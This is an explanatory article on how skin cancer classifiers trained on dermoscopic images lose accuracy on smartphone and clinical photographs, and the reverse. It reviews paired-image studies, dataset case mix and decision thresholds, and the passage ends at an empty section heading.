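# Skin lesion classifiers on dermoscopic images and smartphone photographs

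## How do dermoscopic images differ from smartphone photographs?

A skin lesion classifier is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that uses a picture of a mole, patch or lump on the skin to estimate how likely it is to be cancer. Melanoma, which starts in the pigment cells, is the deadliest of these cancers; basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are more common. Researchers have trained many classifiers on dermoscopic images, which are magnified pictures that a clinician takes through a dermatoscope, an instrument that reduces surface glare and makes structures beneath the skin surface easier to see. A person worried about a mole at home usually has a phone but no dermatoscope, and can supply only a smartphone photograph. This is a type of clinical photograph, or close-up, which is an ordinary picture of a lesion taken with any camera and without a dermatoscope.

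A phone can take both kinds of image, and the difference is the optics in front of its lens. For *DERM12345*, a large dermoscopic collection, dermatologists fitted dermatoscopes to iPhones and recorded lesions at up to tenfold magnification under polarised light.

### What a dermatoscope does

Skin is hard to see into because its surface reflects light. Some light is reflected where it passes from air, with a refractive index of 1, into the oily film on the skin, with an index of about 1.5. *Human Skin Models in Biophotonics* puts this mirror-like reflection at 4–7% of the incoming light. The lower figure follows from the Fresnel equation for light that strikes the surface head-on: ((1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1))² = 0.04. Although small, this reflection obscures the light returning from deeper layers. The naked eye therefore sees mainly the outermost layer of the skin, as dermoscopedia's *Principles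 of Dermoscopy* explains. StatPearls' *Dermoscopy Overview and Extradiagnostic Applications* (2023) adds that a magnifying glass does not help, because reflection and scattering at that layer still block the view.

Dermatoscopes remove the glare in one of two ways. With a non-polarised instrument, the clinician puts alcohol, gel, water or oil on the lesion and presses a glass plate against it. Glass, fluid and skin have similar refractive indices, so much less light reflects off the skin's surface, though an air bubble under the plate brings the reflection back. The light that reaches the lens then comes mostly from the epidermis, the upper layer of skin, and its junction with the dermis below.

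A polarised dermatoscope needs no fluid or contact with the skin. A filter over its lamp passes only light that vibrates in one direction, and a second filter over the lens is turned by 90 degrees. Glare from the skin surface still vibrates in the original direction, so the second filter blocks it. Light that travels deeper scatters many times and no longer vibrates in a single direction, so some of it passes through. The image therefore comes from the dermo-epidermal junction and the upper dermis.

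Polarised and non-polarised dermoscopy show different features. Milia-like cysts, small keratin-filled spots that help to identify a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis, stand out without polarisation and nearly vanish with it. Blood vessels and shiny white streaks are easier to see with polarisation, partly because non-polarised dermoscopy requires a plate pressed on the skin, which makes vessels less visible. Classifiers trained on "dermoscopic images" have often learned from a mixture of the two.

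Magnification and framing vary much less in dermoscopic images than in smartphone photographs. Handheld dermatoscopes magnify about ten times (*Magnified Dermoscopy in Skin Cancer and Infectious Skin Diseases*), hold the camera at a nearly constant distance from the skin, and provide their own light. Their field of view is small; in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, it was at most 14 mm high, and each pixel covered about 5 micrometres of skin. When a lesion is too big for the field, Deda, Goldberg and colleagues (2022), in *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine*, tell the clinician to take several images.

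That small field shows the structures that dermatologists use for diagnosis. The pigment network is a grid of brown lines that follows the ridges where epidermis and dermis meet. Dots of pigment can be less than a tenth of a millimetre across. Thick vessels that branch into fine ones suggest basal cell carcinoma. Seeing these structures helps human examiners. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 review, cites clinical studies in which adding dermoscopy to naked-eye examination raised the share of cancers found from 70.5% to 82.6%.

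### What a phone records instead

A smartphone photograph still shows glare and depends on the light in the room. *Photography in dermatology* (Ali and Thomsen, 2026), which advises clinicians on taking good pictures, warns that flash can wash out subtle changes, whiten dark skin and cause sharp reflections. Mixing daylight and lamplight can distort the colours, as can a bright background. The phone also sets the exposure and white balance automatically. The white balance algorithm, which is meant to make white objects look white, differs between devices, so the same brown mole can look redder on one phone and yellower on another.

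Nothing fixes the distance or angle of a smartphone photograph either. Ali and Thomsen recommend holding the camera 10–20 cm away and square to the skin, with enough of the surrounding body in view to show where the lesion is. Holding the phone further away makes the lesion smaller in the picture and brings in more skin, hair and clothing, while tilting the phone distorts the lesion. *Beyond Blur* (2026), which attempts to screen such pictures automatically before a remote dermatologist sees them, lists resolution, lighting, focal distance, angle and background clutter as sources of variation.

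Ali and Thomsen estimate that today's average phone camera exceeds 50 megapixels and think 5 are enough for clinical work, so more resolution would not close the gap between smartphone photographs and dermoscopic images. Magnification alone does not close it either. *The Role in Teledermoscopy of an Inexpensive and Easy-to-Use Smartphone Device* describes a clip-on microscope lens that uses the phone's own flash. The lens enlarges the skin, but the flash is unpolarised and the device does not allow immersion oil, so glare remains and the structures under the epidermis stay hidden.

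A neural network can easily tell dermoscopic images from smartphone photographs. To pick the dermoscopic images out of more than 30,000 unsorted files, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, labelled 1,501 files by hand as overviews, close-ups or dermoscopic images and trained a network on them. It sorted unseen files correctly 98.68% of the time. If a classifier was trained only on dermoscopic images, a phone photograph is therefore visibly different from its training images.

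### From picture to decision

*GAMF-Net* (Zhuo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phone photographs whose image half is typical of these programs. It first shrinks the picture to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. A network called ResNet18, already trained on a large set of everyday photographs, condenses these to 512 numbers. A last layer computes six weighted sums of the 512, giving one raw score for each diagnosis. The softmax formula then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all six. Adding the probabilities of the cancers gives a malignancy score. Other classifiers have only two outputs, malignant and benign, and produce the score directly.

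Shrinking each image to 224 pixels across makes framing matter more than a phone's pixel count would suggest. A mole 6 mm wide spans 96 of those pixels in a dermoscopic field of 14 mm, but only about 13 in a phone photograph that covers 10 cm of skin. Cropping the photograph around the mole before shrinking it would restore most of the mole's size.

To get from a score to a decision, the developer picks a decision threshold and calls every lesion above it suspicious. There is no natural value. Dascalu, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis*, used 0.0101 on a scale from 0 to 1, where other developers use 0.5. On phone photographs of 198 lesions, all with histopathology (diagnosis of the removed tissue under a microscope), their classifier gave these results:

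| | Called suspicious | Called benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 128 | 42 | 170 |
| Benign | 8 | 20 | 28 |

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier labels suspicious, here 128 / 170, or 75.3%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it labels benign, here 20 / 28, or 71.4%. The specificity estimate is imprecise because there are only 28 benign lesions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 87%. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 42 missed cancers but cause more false alarms.

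Each threshold shows only one trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms, so researchers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random malignant lesion scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dascalu and colleagues obtained 0.821 on the phone photographs. With 170 malignant and 28 benign lesions, this means the classifier correctly ranked about 3,900 of the 4,760 possible malignant-benign pairs.

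Switching from dermoscopic images to smartphone photographs can lower a classifier's sensitivity without changing its AUC. Suppose a classifier gave every smartphone photograph half the score it would give a dermoscopic image of the same lesion. The ranking of the lesions would stay the same, and so would the AUC, but many cancers would fall below the old threshold. A new threshold would fix this, but it would not help if the classifier ranked the lesions wrongly.

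### The collections researchers compare

Most dermoscopic training images come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which holds over 500,000 public images from clinics in many countries. Not every ISIC dataset is dermoscopic, however. The 2024 ISIC competition used images of single lesions cropped from whole-body photographs, and ISIC compares these crops to close-up phone pictures.

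HAM10000 is the part of the archive that appears most often. It has 10,015 dermoscopic images, taken over 20 years with several devices at a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. They include 6,705 images of nevi (ordinary moles), 1,113 of melanomas and 514 of basal cell carcinomas. Histopathology confirmed 53.3% of the diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues cropped many of the Viennese images to centre the lesion, corrected underexposure and yellow or green casts by hand, and removed out-of-focus images. They also excluded lesions with no pigment. They warn that images taken by end users, especially lay people, may look different.

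The usual collection of smartphone images is PAD-UFES-20, from a free skin-treatment programme in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020) describes 2,298 images of 1,641 lesions in 1,373 patients. Phones, resolution and lighting all vary, and the team did not correct the colours. But the photographs were taken at clinic appointments, the app let the user crop to the lesion, and reviewers deleted images in which they could not make out the lesion. These conditions are fairly favourable, probably more so than when people photograph their own skin at home.

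PAD-UFES-20 has a very different mix of diagnoses from HAM10000, with 845 images of basal cell carcinoma, 730 of actinic keratosis (a rough patch of sun damage that can progress to cancer) and only 52 of melanoma. If a classifier caught 80% of those 52, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show much about how well it detects melanoma. Every cancer in the collection was biopsied, compared with a quarter of the nevi. Dermatologists skipped the biopsy when they agreed that there was no tumour, so many of the benign lesions are probably easy to classify. *PRISM*, a 2026 paper, describes an enlarged version with 16,318 samples from 6,063 patients.

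### Acquisition shift and case mix

Testing a HAM10000 classifier on PAD-UFES-20 changes the instrument. It also changes the country, the patients, the diagnoses and the way somebody confirmed them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) supplies a vocabulary for separating these changes. Write Y for the diagnosis, Z for the lesion as it really is in the skin, and X for the picture. Disease shapes the lesion and the lesion shapes the picture, so the probability of meeting any combination of the three factorises:

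P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z | Y) · P(X | Z)

Acquisition shift is a change in the last factor, the way a given lesion becomes a picture. *RadEdit* (2023) attributes it to differences in hardware, software or imaging protocols. Swapping a dermatoscope for a phone is an extreme example. Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), how common each diagnosis is. Case mix is a broader everyday term that covers P(Y), the kinds of patient and how difficult their lesions are.

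In practice, datasets that differ in imaging technology also differ in patients and disease frequency. The two dermatology datasets in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), one from US clinics and the other from Australia and New Zealand, differed in all three. The mix of diagnoses differs greatly between dermoscopic and phone images. *MIFR* (2026) kept only melanoma, nevus and basal cell carcinoma from each source, and basal cell carcinoma made up 74.0% of the remaining phone images from PAD-UFES-20 and 16.8% of the remaining dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019.

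A gap that large in the mix of diagnoses can make a classifier appear to fail on smartphone photographs even when the camera has no effect. For example, a classifier that detects 90% of melanomas and 50% of basal cell carcinomas in any kind of image would have a combined sensitivity for the two cancers of 77% on HAM10000 and 52% on PAD-UFES-20. A careless reader would blame the phone for this 25-point drop, which comes entirely from the different proportions of the two cancers.

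Other figures change even more with the share of cancers in the test. In the table above, only 20 of the 62 lesions called benign were benign, about a third, largely because 86% of the lesions in that test were cancers. If one in twenty lesions were malignant, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 98% of the "benign" verdicts right.

The distinction matters for choosing a correction as well as for identifying the cause of errors. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that methods for countering acquisition shift fail when the change is actually in prevalence.

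### Why paired images matter

The most direct way to hold the case mix constant is to photograph each lesion twice, once through a dermatoscope and once without. The patient, diagnosis and difficulty are then identical, and only P(X | Z) changes. Dascalu and colleagues did not have paired images. They report an AUC of 0.911 on dermoscopic images and 0.821 on phone photographs, but most of the dermoscopic images came from HAM10000 and most of the phone photographs from PAD-UFES-20. They matched the two groups reasonably well on age and sex and used the same benign diagnosis in both. However, basal cell carcinomas made up 73% of the cancers in one group and 82% in the other, and the difficulty of the individual lesions is unknown. They acknowledge that the ideal study would image the same patient both ways, although they doubt that the result would differ much.

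MILK10k and the MIDAS dataset both provide such pairs. According to ISIC, MILK10k has one clinical close-up and one dermoscopic image of each of 5,240 lesions (10,480 images in all), from contributors in Vienna, Ankara, Queensland, New York and Skopje. The lesions fall into 11 broad diagnostic categories, and *MILK10k* (2025) stresses that they include non-pigmented ones, which HAM10000 leaves out. A separate test set, ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, has 958 images of another 479 lesions. The organisers keep its diagnoses hidden so that nobody can tune a classifier to them, and they intend the set for studies of human readers as well as tests of classifiers.

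Clinicians biopsied or excised 95.7% of the lesions in MILK10k's image pairs, so the collection over-represents moles and patches that already looked worrying. A classifier's specificity may therefore be lower on MILK10k than on the ordinary spots people photograph at home. ISIC also describes the non-dermoscopic picture in each pair only as a clinical close-up. Like a phone photograph, a clinical close-up has glare and lacks subsurface detail, but it doesn't necessarily have the poor light, odd angle or missed focus of a picture that a patient takes alone.

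## How much accuracy does a dermoscopy-trained classifier lose on photographs?

Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, tested a commercial classifier on two pictures of each of 350 lesions, one taken through a dermatoscope and one without. The classifier detected 88.2% of the cancers on the dermoscopic images and 60.5% on the photographs. Both sets of images show the same lesions, so a difference in case mix cannot explain the drop.

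### The Heidelberg test

The classifier was Moleanalyzer pro, which the German company FotoFinder sells in Europe as a medical device. It is a neural network based on Google's Inception_v4 design and trained on 129,487 dermoscopic images, 100,021 of benign lesions and 29,466 of malignant ones. It shrinks each picture to 299 × 299 pixels and gives it a malignancy score from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 counts as suspicious. For the main comparison, the team used the same network and threshold on dermoscopic images and photographs.

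The Heidelberg clinic photographed the lesions during routine care between 2014 and 2024, and none had been in the training set. The team counted 195 lesions as malignant. More than half of these were melanomas, and 15 were actinic keratosis or Bowen disease, which are precancerous or very early forms of skin cancer. About half of the 155 benign lesions were nevi, and the rest included seborrhoeic keratoses and vascular growths. Histopathology confirmed 321 of the 350 diagnoses. For 28 of the other 29, three specialists agreed that the lesion was benign, and at least two years of follow-up showed nothing suspicious.

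| | Dermoscopic images | Clinical photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions called suspicious | 172 of 195 (88.2%) | 118 of 195 (60.5%) |
| Benign lesions called benign | 107 of 155 (69.0%) | 123 of 155 (79.4%) |
| All lesions called correctly | 279 of 350 (79.7%) | 241 of 350 (68.9%) |
| AUC | 0.866 | 0.780 |

The classifier missed 54 more cancers on the photographs than on the dermoscopic images, and raised 16 fewer false alarms. It also ranked the photographed lesions less accurately, scoring the benign lesion above the malignant one in about 6,650 of the 30,225 possible malignant-benign pairs, compared with about 4,050 on dermoscopic images.

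Vollmer and colleagues report confidence intervals of 0.860–0.873 and 0.772–0.790 for the two AUCs, which are implausibly narrow for 350 lesions. The usual approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula, gives roughly 0.83–0.90 and 0.73–0.83. The size of the drop is therefore less certain than the reported intervals suggest, although a statistical comparison of the two AUCs shows that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

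The classifier's "benign" verdicts were less reliable on photographs than on dermoscopic images, even though its specificity was higher. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that clinical photographs, "with their high specificity", may be effective for triaging clearly benign lesions, but safe triage depends mainly on sensitivity, because the danger is calling a cancer benign. Of the 130 lesions that the classifier called benign on dermoscopic images, 23 were malignant, compared with 77 of the 200 it called benign on photographs. If only one lesion in twenty were malignant, 0.9% of the "benign" verdicts on dermoscopic images would be cancers, and almost three times that share, 2.6%, on photographs.

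### One lesion, two verdicts

The classifier was right on both the dermoscopic image and the photograph for 203 lesions and wrong on both for 33. It was right only on the dermoscopic image for 76 lesions and only on the photograph for 38.

The difference between the last two numbers is the net loss, 38 correct answers, or about 11 percentage points of accuracy. But the verdict changed between the two pictures for 114 of the 350 lesions, about one in three. The classifier has only two possible verdicts, so these are the lesions it got right on one picture and wrong on the other. Some of these reversals might also occur between two dermoscopic images of the same lesion, because networks of this type can react to small changes in position and scale. The study has no repeat dermoscopic images, so how many would is unknown.

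The totals in the table above imply that at least 54 of the 76 lesions the classifier got right only on dermoscopy were cancers. They also imply that at least 16 of the 38 lesions it got right only on the photograph were benign.

The extra misses occurred in every group of cancers:

| Diagnosis | Lesions | Missed on dermoscopic images | Missed on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 106 | 8 | 38 |
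| Basal cell carcinoma | 35 | 1 | 13 |
| Actinic keratosis or Bowen disease | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other cancers, including metastases | 33 | 10 | 18 |

Melanoma is the largest group, and the classifier missed one melanoma in thirteen on dermoscopic images and more than one in three on photographs. The extra misses included melanomas of the most common type, superficial spreading melanoma. The classifier caught all 25 of these on dermoscopic images but missed 11 on photographs. It also caught all 11 nodular melanomas, which tend to grow quickly, on dermoscopic images but missed 3 on photographs.

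Among pigmented lesions alone, sensitivity fell from 92.5% to 65.6%, about as much as in the whole sample, so lack of pigment does not explain the result either.

The classifier missed almost a third of the other cancers (last row of the table) even on dermoscopic images, and all ten of those misses were metastases of melanoma. Vollmer and colleagues think it misses rare lesions because the training data contain so few of them, which better images would not fix.

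### Lower scores and a damaged ranking

In most diagnostic groups, both benign and malignant, the classifier gave photographs markedly lower malignancy scores than dermoscopic images. Because the threshold stayed at 0.5, these lower scores largely explain why it missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. It called 150 of the 350 lesions suspicious on photographs, compared with 220 on dermoscopic images. The number of nevi it wrongly called suspicious fell from 17 to 10 out of 77 because it was less likely to call any lesion suspicious, not because it had become better at recognising harmless moles.

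A plausible explanation for the fall in scores is that the network learned to recognise cancer partly from structures under the skin surface, which a photograph does not show. Without them, its scores may shift towards the benign class, which made up 77% of its training images. The experiment does not test this explanation.

If photographs lowered all scores by the same amount, a lower threshold would correct for it. Vollmer and colleagues tried a lower threshold of 0.310, which gave the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Sensitivity on the photographs rose from 60.5% to 69.7%, and specificity fell from 79.4% to 74.8%. The new threshold caught 18 more cancers and produced 7 more false alarms. This is a worthwhile improvement, but it recovers only a third of the 54 cancers lost by using photographs instead of dermoscopic images.

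Changing the threshold can recover only part of the sensitivity lost on photographs. At a threshold of 0.310, sensitivity and specificity on photographs add up to 144.5%, and no other threshold gives a higher sum. On dermoscopic images, they add up to 157.2% at the ordinary threshold of 0.5. If the threshold for photographs were lowered from 0.310 until specificity matched the 69.0% seen on dermoscopic images, sensitivity would be at most 144.5 − 69.0 = 75.5%. It would be at least the 69.7% reached at 0.310, because lowering a threshold never reduces sensitivity. Sensitivity would therefore still be 12.7 to 18.5 points below the 88.2% seen on dermoscopic images, compared with the original loss of 27.7 points. This remaining loss, about half of the original or more, is due to worse ranking.

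Even this result is probably a little optimistic if the team chose the threshold on the same photographs it used to measure the improvement. A threshold chosen in advance would usually do slightly worse on new photographs.

Scores changed unevenly between dermoscopic images and photographs, as basal cell carcinoma shows. Vollmer and colleagues list it among the few diagnoses whose scores were not generally lower on photographs, yet the classifier missed 13 of 35 basal cell carcinomas on photographs, up from 1 on dermoscopic images. A uniform fall in scores could not produce both results. Most likely, many of these lesions kept high scores while a minority scored much lower. Uneven changes like these alter how the lesions rank, which a new threshold cannot correct.

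### How far the Heidelberg result reaches

The 350 lesions are a convenience sample from one hospital, meaning the team selected suitable cases from the clinic's files instead of taking every patient who came in. Most of the patients had light skin. The overall sensitivity also depends on which cancers are in the sample, because sensitivity on photographs was 64% for melanoma and 45% for the mixed group of other cancers.

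The selection of lesions may also have affected the specificities. Histopathology was available for 82% of the benign lesions, so a doctor had removed or sampled most of them, presumably because something looked worrying. At a clinic that uses dermatoscopes, some of that worry would have come from the dermoscopic view. Harmless lesions that also look harmless through a dermatoscope are therefore probably under-represented, which would lower specificity on the dermoscopic images more than on the photographs. Part of the rise from 69.0% to 79.4% could come from this selection. The missed cancers are harder to explain this way, although a cancer that looked harmless through the dermatoscope might never have entered the files.

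The photographs were favourable to the classifier. Professionals took them, mostly with single-lens reflex cameras, and the team cropped them to reduce distractions such as ink marks on the skin and dark corners. Cropping also kept the lesions from becoming tiny when the network shrank the pictures. Patients who take their own pictures may not crop them, or may focus on the wrong thing, so the loss of accuracy could well be larger.

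Only 39 of the 350 photographs came from smartphones. On these, Vollmer and colleagues report a sensitivity of 65.2% (95% confidence interval 44.9% to 81.2%) and a specificity of 100% (78.5% to 100%). For the other cameras, sensitivity was 59.9% and specificity 78.4%. The confidence interval for smartphone sensitivity is too wide to tell whether phones preserved signs of cancer better or worse than the other cameras.

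The specificity of 100% for phones looks like a mistake. On photographs, the classifier correctly identified 123 of the 155 benign lesions. The published figure for the other cameras corresponds to 109 of 139, which leaves 14 of 16 for the phones, or 87.5%. Vollmer and colleagues suggest the 100% may mean that poorer images receive lower scores. They may be right, but 14 of 16 is very weak evidence for it.

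Three of the seven authors had received honoraria or travel expenses from companies including FotoFinder, which makes the classifier. This gives little reason to doubt the drop in accuracy on photographs, because that result is unfavorable to the product. The connection is more relevant to the paper's recommendation that clinics without specialists should have affordable digital dermatoscopes, a change that would benefit FotoFinder's business.

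### The network that matched 145 dermatologists

An older result seems to point the other way. Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *A convolutional neural network trained with dermoscopic images performed on par with 145 dermatologists*, trained a network on 12,378 dermoscopic images and no clinical photographs, then compared its answers on 100 clinical photographs with those of dermatologists at 12 German university hospitals. The dermatologists caught 89.4% of the melanomas on average, with a specificity of 64.4%. At the same sensitivity, the network had a specificity of 68.2%. The team described this as the first dermatologist-level performance on photographs by a network that had not been trained on them.

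The network's match with dermatologists on the 100 photographs shows that some of what a network learns from dermoscopic images carries over to photographs. The Heidelberg AUC of 0.780, which is far better than chance, also supports this. But the match doesn't show how much accuracy the network lost, because there were no dermoscopic images of the same lesions to test it on. The dermatologists' results can't replace that missing score. They were also working from photographs, without a dermatoscope, so the network could have lost a lot of accuracy and still matched them.

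The photographs also seem to have been easy. A companion paper, *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019), describes them alongside a set of 100 dermoscopic images of other lesions. Each set has 20 melanomas and 80 nevi. On the dermoscopic set, dermatologists had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60.0%, both lower than on the photographs. Dermoscopy normally helps dermatologists, so the lesions in the photographs were probably easier, and Brinker and colleagues conclude that performance depends largely on which images go into the test. Biopsies had confirmed 29 of the 80 nevi in the dermoscopic set but none of those in the photographs, and doctors tend to biopsy the nevi that look like melanoma.

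Another network from the same group, also trained on 12,378 dermoscopic images, was tested on dermoscopic images. *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging for Early Detection*, a systematic review, reports that its specificity was 86.5% at the dermatologists' sensitivity of 74.1%, which put it 26.5 points ahead of them in specificity. On photographs the lead was 3.8 points, or three of the 80 nevi. Subtracting one lead from the other would not properly measure the loss, because the two comparisons used different lesions and sensitivities. Still, the lead would be expected to shrink like this if a network lost much of its accuracy on photographs.

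Brinker and colleagues measured the network's specificity at the point where its sensitivity equalled the dermatologists'. In effect, this chooses a new threshold to suit the test photographs, an adjustment that a classifier installed with a fixed threshold does not get. The comparison therefore cannot show whether scores on photographs are too low for a fixed threshold, because halving every score would not have changed the result. In Heidelberg, the fixed threshold of 0.5 accounted for a substantial part of the missed cancers.

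The test included only 20 melanomas, which adds further uncertainty because each one changes sensitivity by 5 percentage points. The network's specificity also ranged from 47.5% to 86.25%, with an average of 68.2%. "On par with dermatologists" fairly describes the averages, but the test could not have detected a moderate difference in either direction.

### A near-total loss of sensitivity on clinic photographs

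Classifiers lose much more accuracy when the photographs come from a different collection than the dermoscopic images. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection of 656 clinical photographs from Stanford clinics, 171 of malignant lesions and 485 of benign ones. Clinic staff took the photographs from about 15 cm away, typically with a clinic smartphone, and histopathology confirmed every diagnosis.

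One classifier the team tested was trained only on HAM10000's dermoscopic images. Its AUC was 0.92 on HAM10000 images held back from training and 0.67 on DDI. Its sensitivity fell from 68% to 6%, and its specificity on DDI was 99%. It recognised about ten of the 171 cancers in DDI and called almost every other lesion benign.

The threshold was unsuitable for DDI. Daneshjou and colleagues had chosen the value that gave the best F1 score on HAM10000 images, which balances sensitivity against the share of suspicious verdicts that are correct. They kept it unchanged for DDI because commercial developers also fix their thresholds in advance. The classifier ranked lesions better in patients with the lightest skin than in those with dark skin, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.57, but at the fixed threshold it caught only one of the 49 cancers on the lightest skin (2%).

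The change of camera may not be the main reason for the lower AUC on DDI, even though the drop looks like an extreme version of the one Vollmer and colleagues saw. DDI differs from HAM10000 in several other ways. About a third of its photographs show dark skin, whereas HAM10000 came from predominantly white patients. DDI also contains rare cancers. Its benign lesions include abscesses, eczema, scars and warts, whereas HAM10000 collects pigmented spots. All of DDI's benign lesions had looked doubtful enough for a biopsy.

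Daneshjou and colleagues' subgroups allow a rough check on two of these differences. Leaving out the uncommon diseases raises the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71. Also restricting the test to light skin raises it to 0.75 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.82). That is still well below 0.92, but the unfamiliar benign conditions and the biopsy selection remain, so the camera does not explain all of the remaining gap.

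The other two classifiers in the study are a useful control, because both had already seen clinical photographs in training:

| Classifier | Training images | AUC on its original test | AUC on DDI | Sensitivity on DDI | Specificity on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 model | Dermoscopic only | 0.92 | 0.67 | 6% | 99% |
| DeepDerm | Dermoscopic and clinical | 0.88 | 0.56 | 53% | 53% |
| ModelDerm | Mostly clinical | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 36% | 83% |

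The HAM10000 model, which was trained only on dermoscopic images, lost slightly less AUC than the other two and finished at least level with them. It should have lost the most if the change of instrument were the main problem. The comparison with DeepDerm is especially close because Daneshjou and colleagues trained both networks in the same way and changed only the data. They suggest that more reliable labels helped the HAM10000 model, since histopathology had confirmed all the cancers in its training data. DDI was difficult even for classifiers whose training included photographs, so a large part of the HAM10000 model's fall from 0.92 to 0.67 probably has nothing to do with the change of instrument.

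Sensitivity collapsed only for the HAM10000 model, which classified nearly every lesion as benign. This is consistent with photographs lowering the scores of a dermoscopy-trained network, but one model at one threshold is weak evidence. DeepDerm had higher sensitivity but distinguished cancers from benign lesions poorly, flagging 53% of the cancers and 47% of the benign lesions as suspicious.

Other comparisons that use different lesions for each kind of image also can't isolate the effect of the image type. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found substantially lower performance in community and smartphone settings. Those settings also have different patients and diseases from specialist clinics, so the finding doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the phone photographs.

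In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a network on HAM10000 and another large ISIC collection, then froze it and trained a simple classifier on the 2,048 numbers it produces for each image. On the original collections, balanced accuracy, the average share of each category that the classifier gets right, was 0.62 over eight diagnoses. On SCIN, whose photographs mostly show rashes, infections and other non-cancerous conditions, it was 0.21 over seven broad categories, where guessing would give 0.14. Because the conditions and categories changed along with the type of image, the drop can't be attributed to the use of photographs alone.

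Kunwor and colleagues attribute the collapse to the unfamiliar diseases. They rule out the explanation that the network simply wasn't trained on the names of those diseases, because images of the same condition barely cluster together in its output even when names aren't used. But the network was trained on dermoscopic images and SCIN contains ordinary photographs, so the type of image changed along with the diseases. A network that relied on dermoscopic detail could fail to group photographs of any disease. Researchers could test this by using paired collections such as MILK10k to run the same analysis on photographs of the types of cancers and moles the network was trained on.

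## Do classifiers trained on photographs fail on dermoscopic images?

Few researchers have tested photograph-trained classifiers on dermoscopic images, and the two most direct tests gave conflicting results. In one, a classifier called ModelDerm did worse on dermoscopic images than on photographs of the same lesions. In the other, small networks trained on photographs distinguished melanomas from nevi slightly better on dermoscopic images than on photographs from other collections.

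### The MIDAS collection

The ModelDerm result comes from a dataset of paired images built at two American hospitals. Chiou, Omiye and colleagues enrolled 796 patients, 734 at Stanford and 62 at the Cleveland Clinic, for *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* (preprint 2024; NEJM AI 2025). Most had a lesion that a dermatologist wanted to biopsy, and the others came in because a remote consultation had raised concern. The team enrolled patients prospectively, before anyone knew the biopsy result, so it could not pick lesions that suited a classifier. The Heidelberg team, by contrast, chose its 350 lesions from old files.

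Staff photographed each lesion with an iPhone, iPod or iPad from 15 cm and again from 30 cm, without flash, and then through a digital dermatoscope. The 1,290 lesions yielded 1,187 dermoscopic images, 1,198 photographs at 15 cm and 1,185 at 30 cm. Another 260 pictures came from patients or their family doctors.

The main analysis covers the 1,046 lesions that doctors biopsied. Nevi made up 22.4% and basal cell carcinomas 20.3%. There were 93 melanomas, about half of them confined to the epidermis. The analysis excludes the other 244 lesions, mostly harmless-looking spots that served as controls. Excluding them means every tested lesion has a firm diagnosis, but it also removes many easy benign cases. The dermatologists' first guesses, made in person, had a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 80.0% for cancer.

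### ModelDerm and DeepDerm on three kinds of image

ModelDerm classifies 184 skin diseases. It looks for a lesion in the picture, then passes it to a group of neural networks. Its malignancy score is the sum of the probabilities for the cancers plus a fifth of the probabilities for precancerous conditions. Chiou and colleagues say its developers trained it only on clinical photographs, but Daneshjou and colleagues describe the training images as mostly clinical. It did worse on the dermoscopic images than on the photographs, as the team had expected. Nearly all the lesions appear in both sets, so a difference in case mix is very unlikely to explain the result.

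This is the clearest evidence that a classifier trained on photographs loses accuracy on dermoscopic images, but it covers only the 2019 version of one classifier. Han, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea*, have since studied ModelDerm on hospital images and on requests to its public website. The MIDAS comparison would be fairly easy to repeat with a newer classifier, because nearly all the Stanford cases can be downloaded from Stanford AIMI's *MRA-MIDAS*.

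DeepDerm, which was trained on both kinds of image, generally did best on dermoscopic images. It recognised 37% of the malignant lesions on dermoscopic images, 30% on photographs taken at 15 cm and only 17% on those taken at 30 cm. Its specificity was slightly lower on dermoscopic images, and its overall accuracy hardly differed. DeepDerm may therefore have been more likely to classify any lesion as malignant on dermoscopic images, without being much better at distinguishing malignant from benign lesions. The Heidelberg classifier also classified more lesions as suspicious on dermoscopic images.

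The seven-point difference is also imprecise. MIDAS has a few hundred malignant lesions, so the 95% margin of error would be about six or seven points if the two sets of images showed different lesions. They show the same lesions, which should narrow the margin, but the true advantage could still be small. Results from a classifier trained on both kinds of image also can't establish how well one trained only on photographs would perform on dermoscopic images.

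### Large losses on familiar kinds of image

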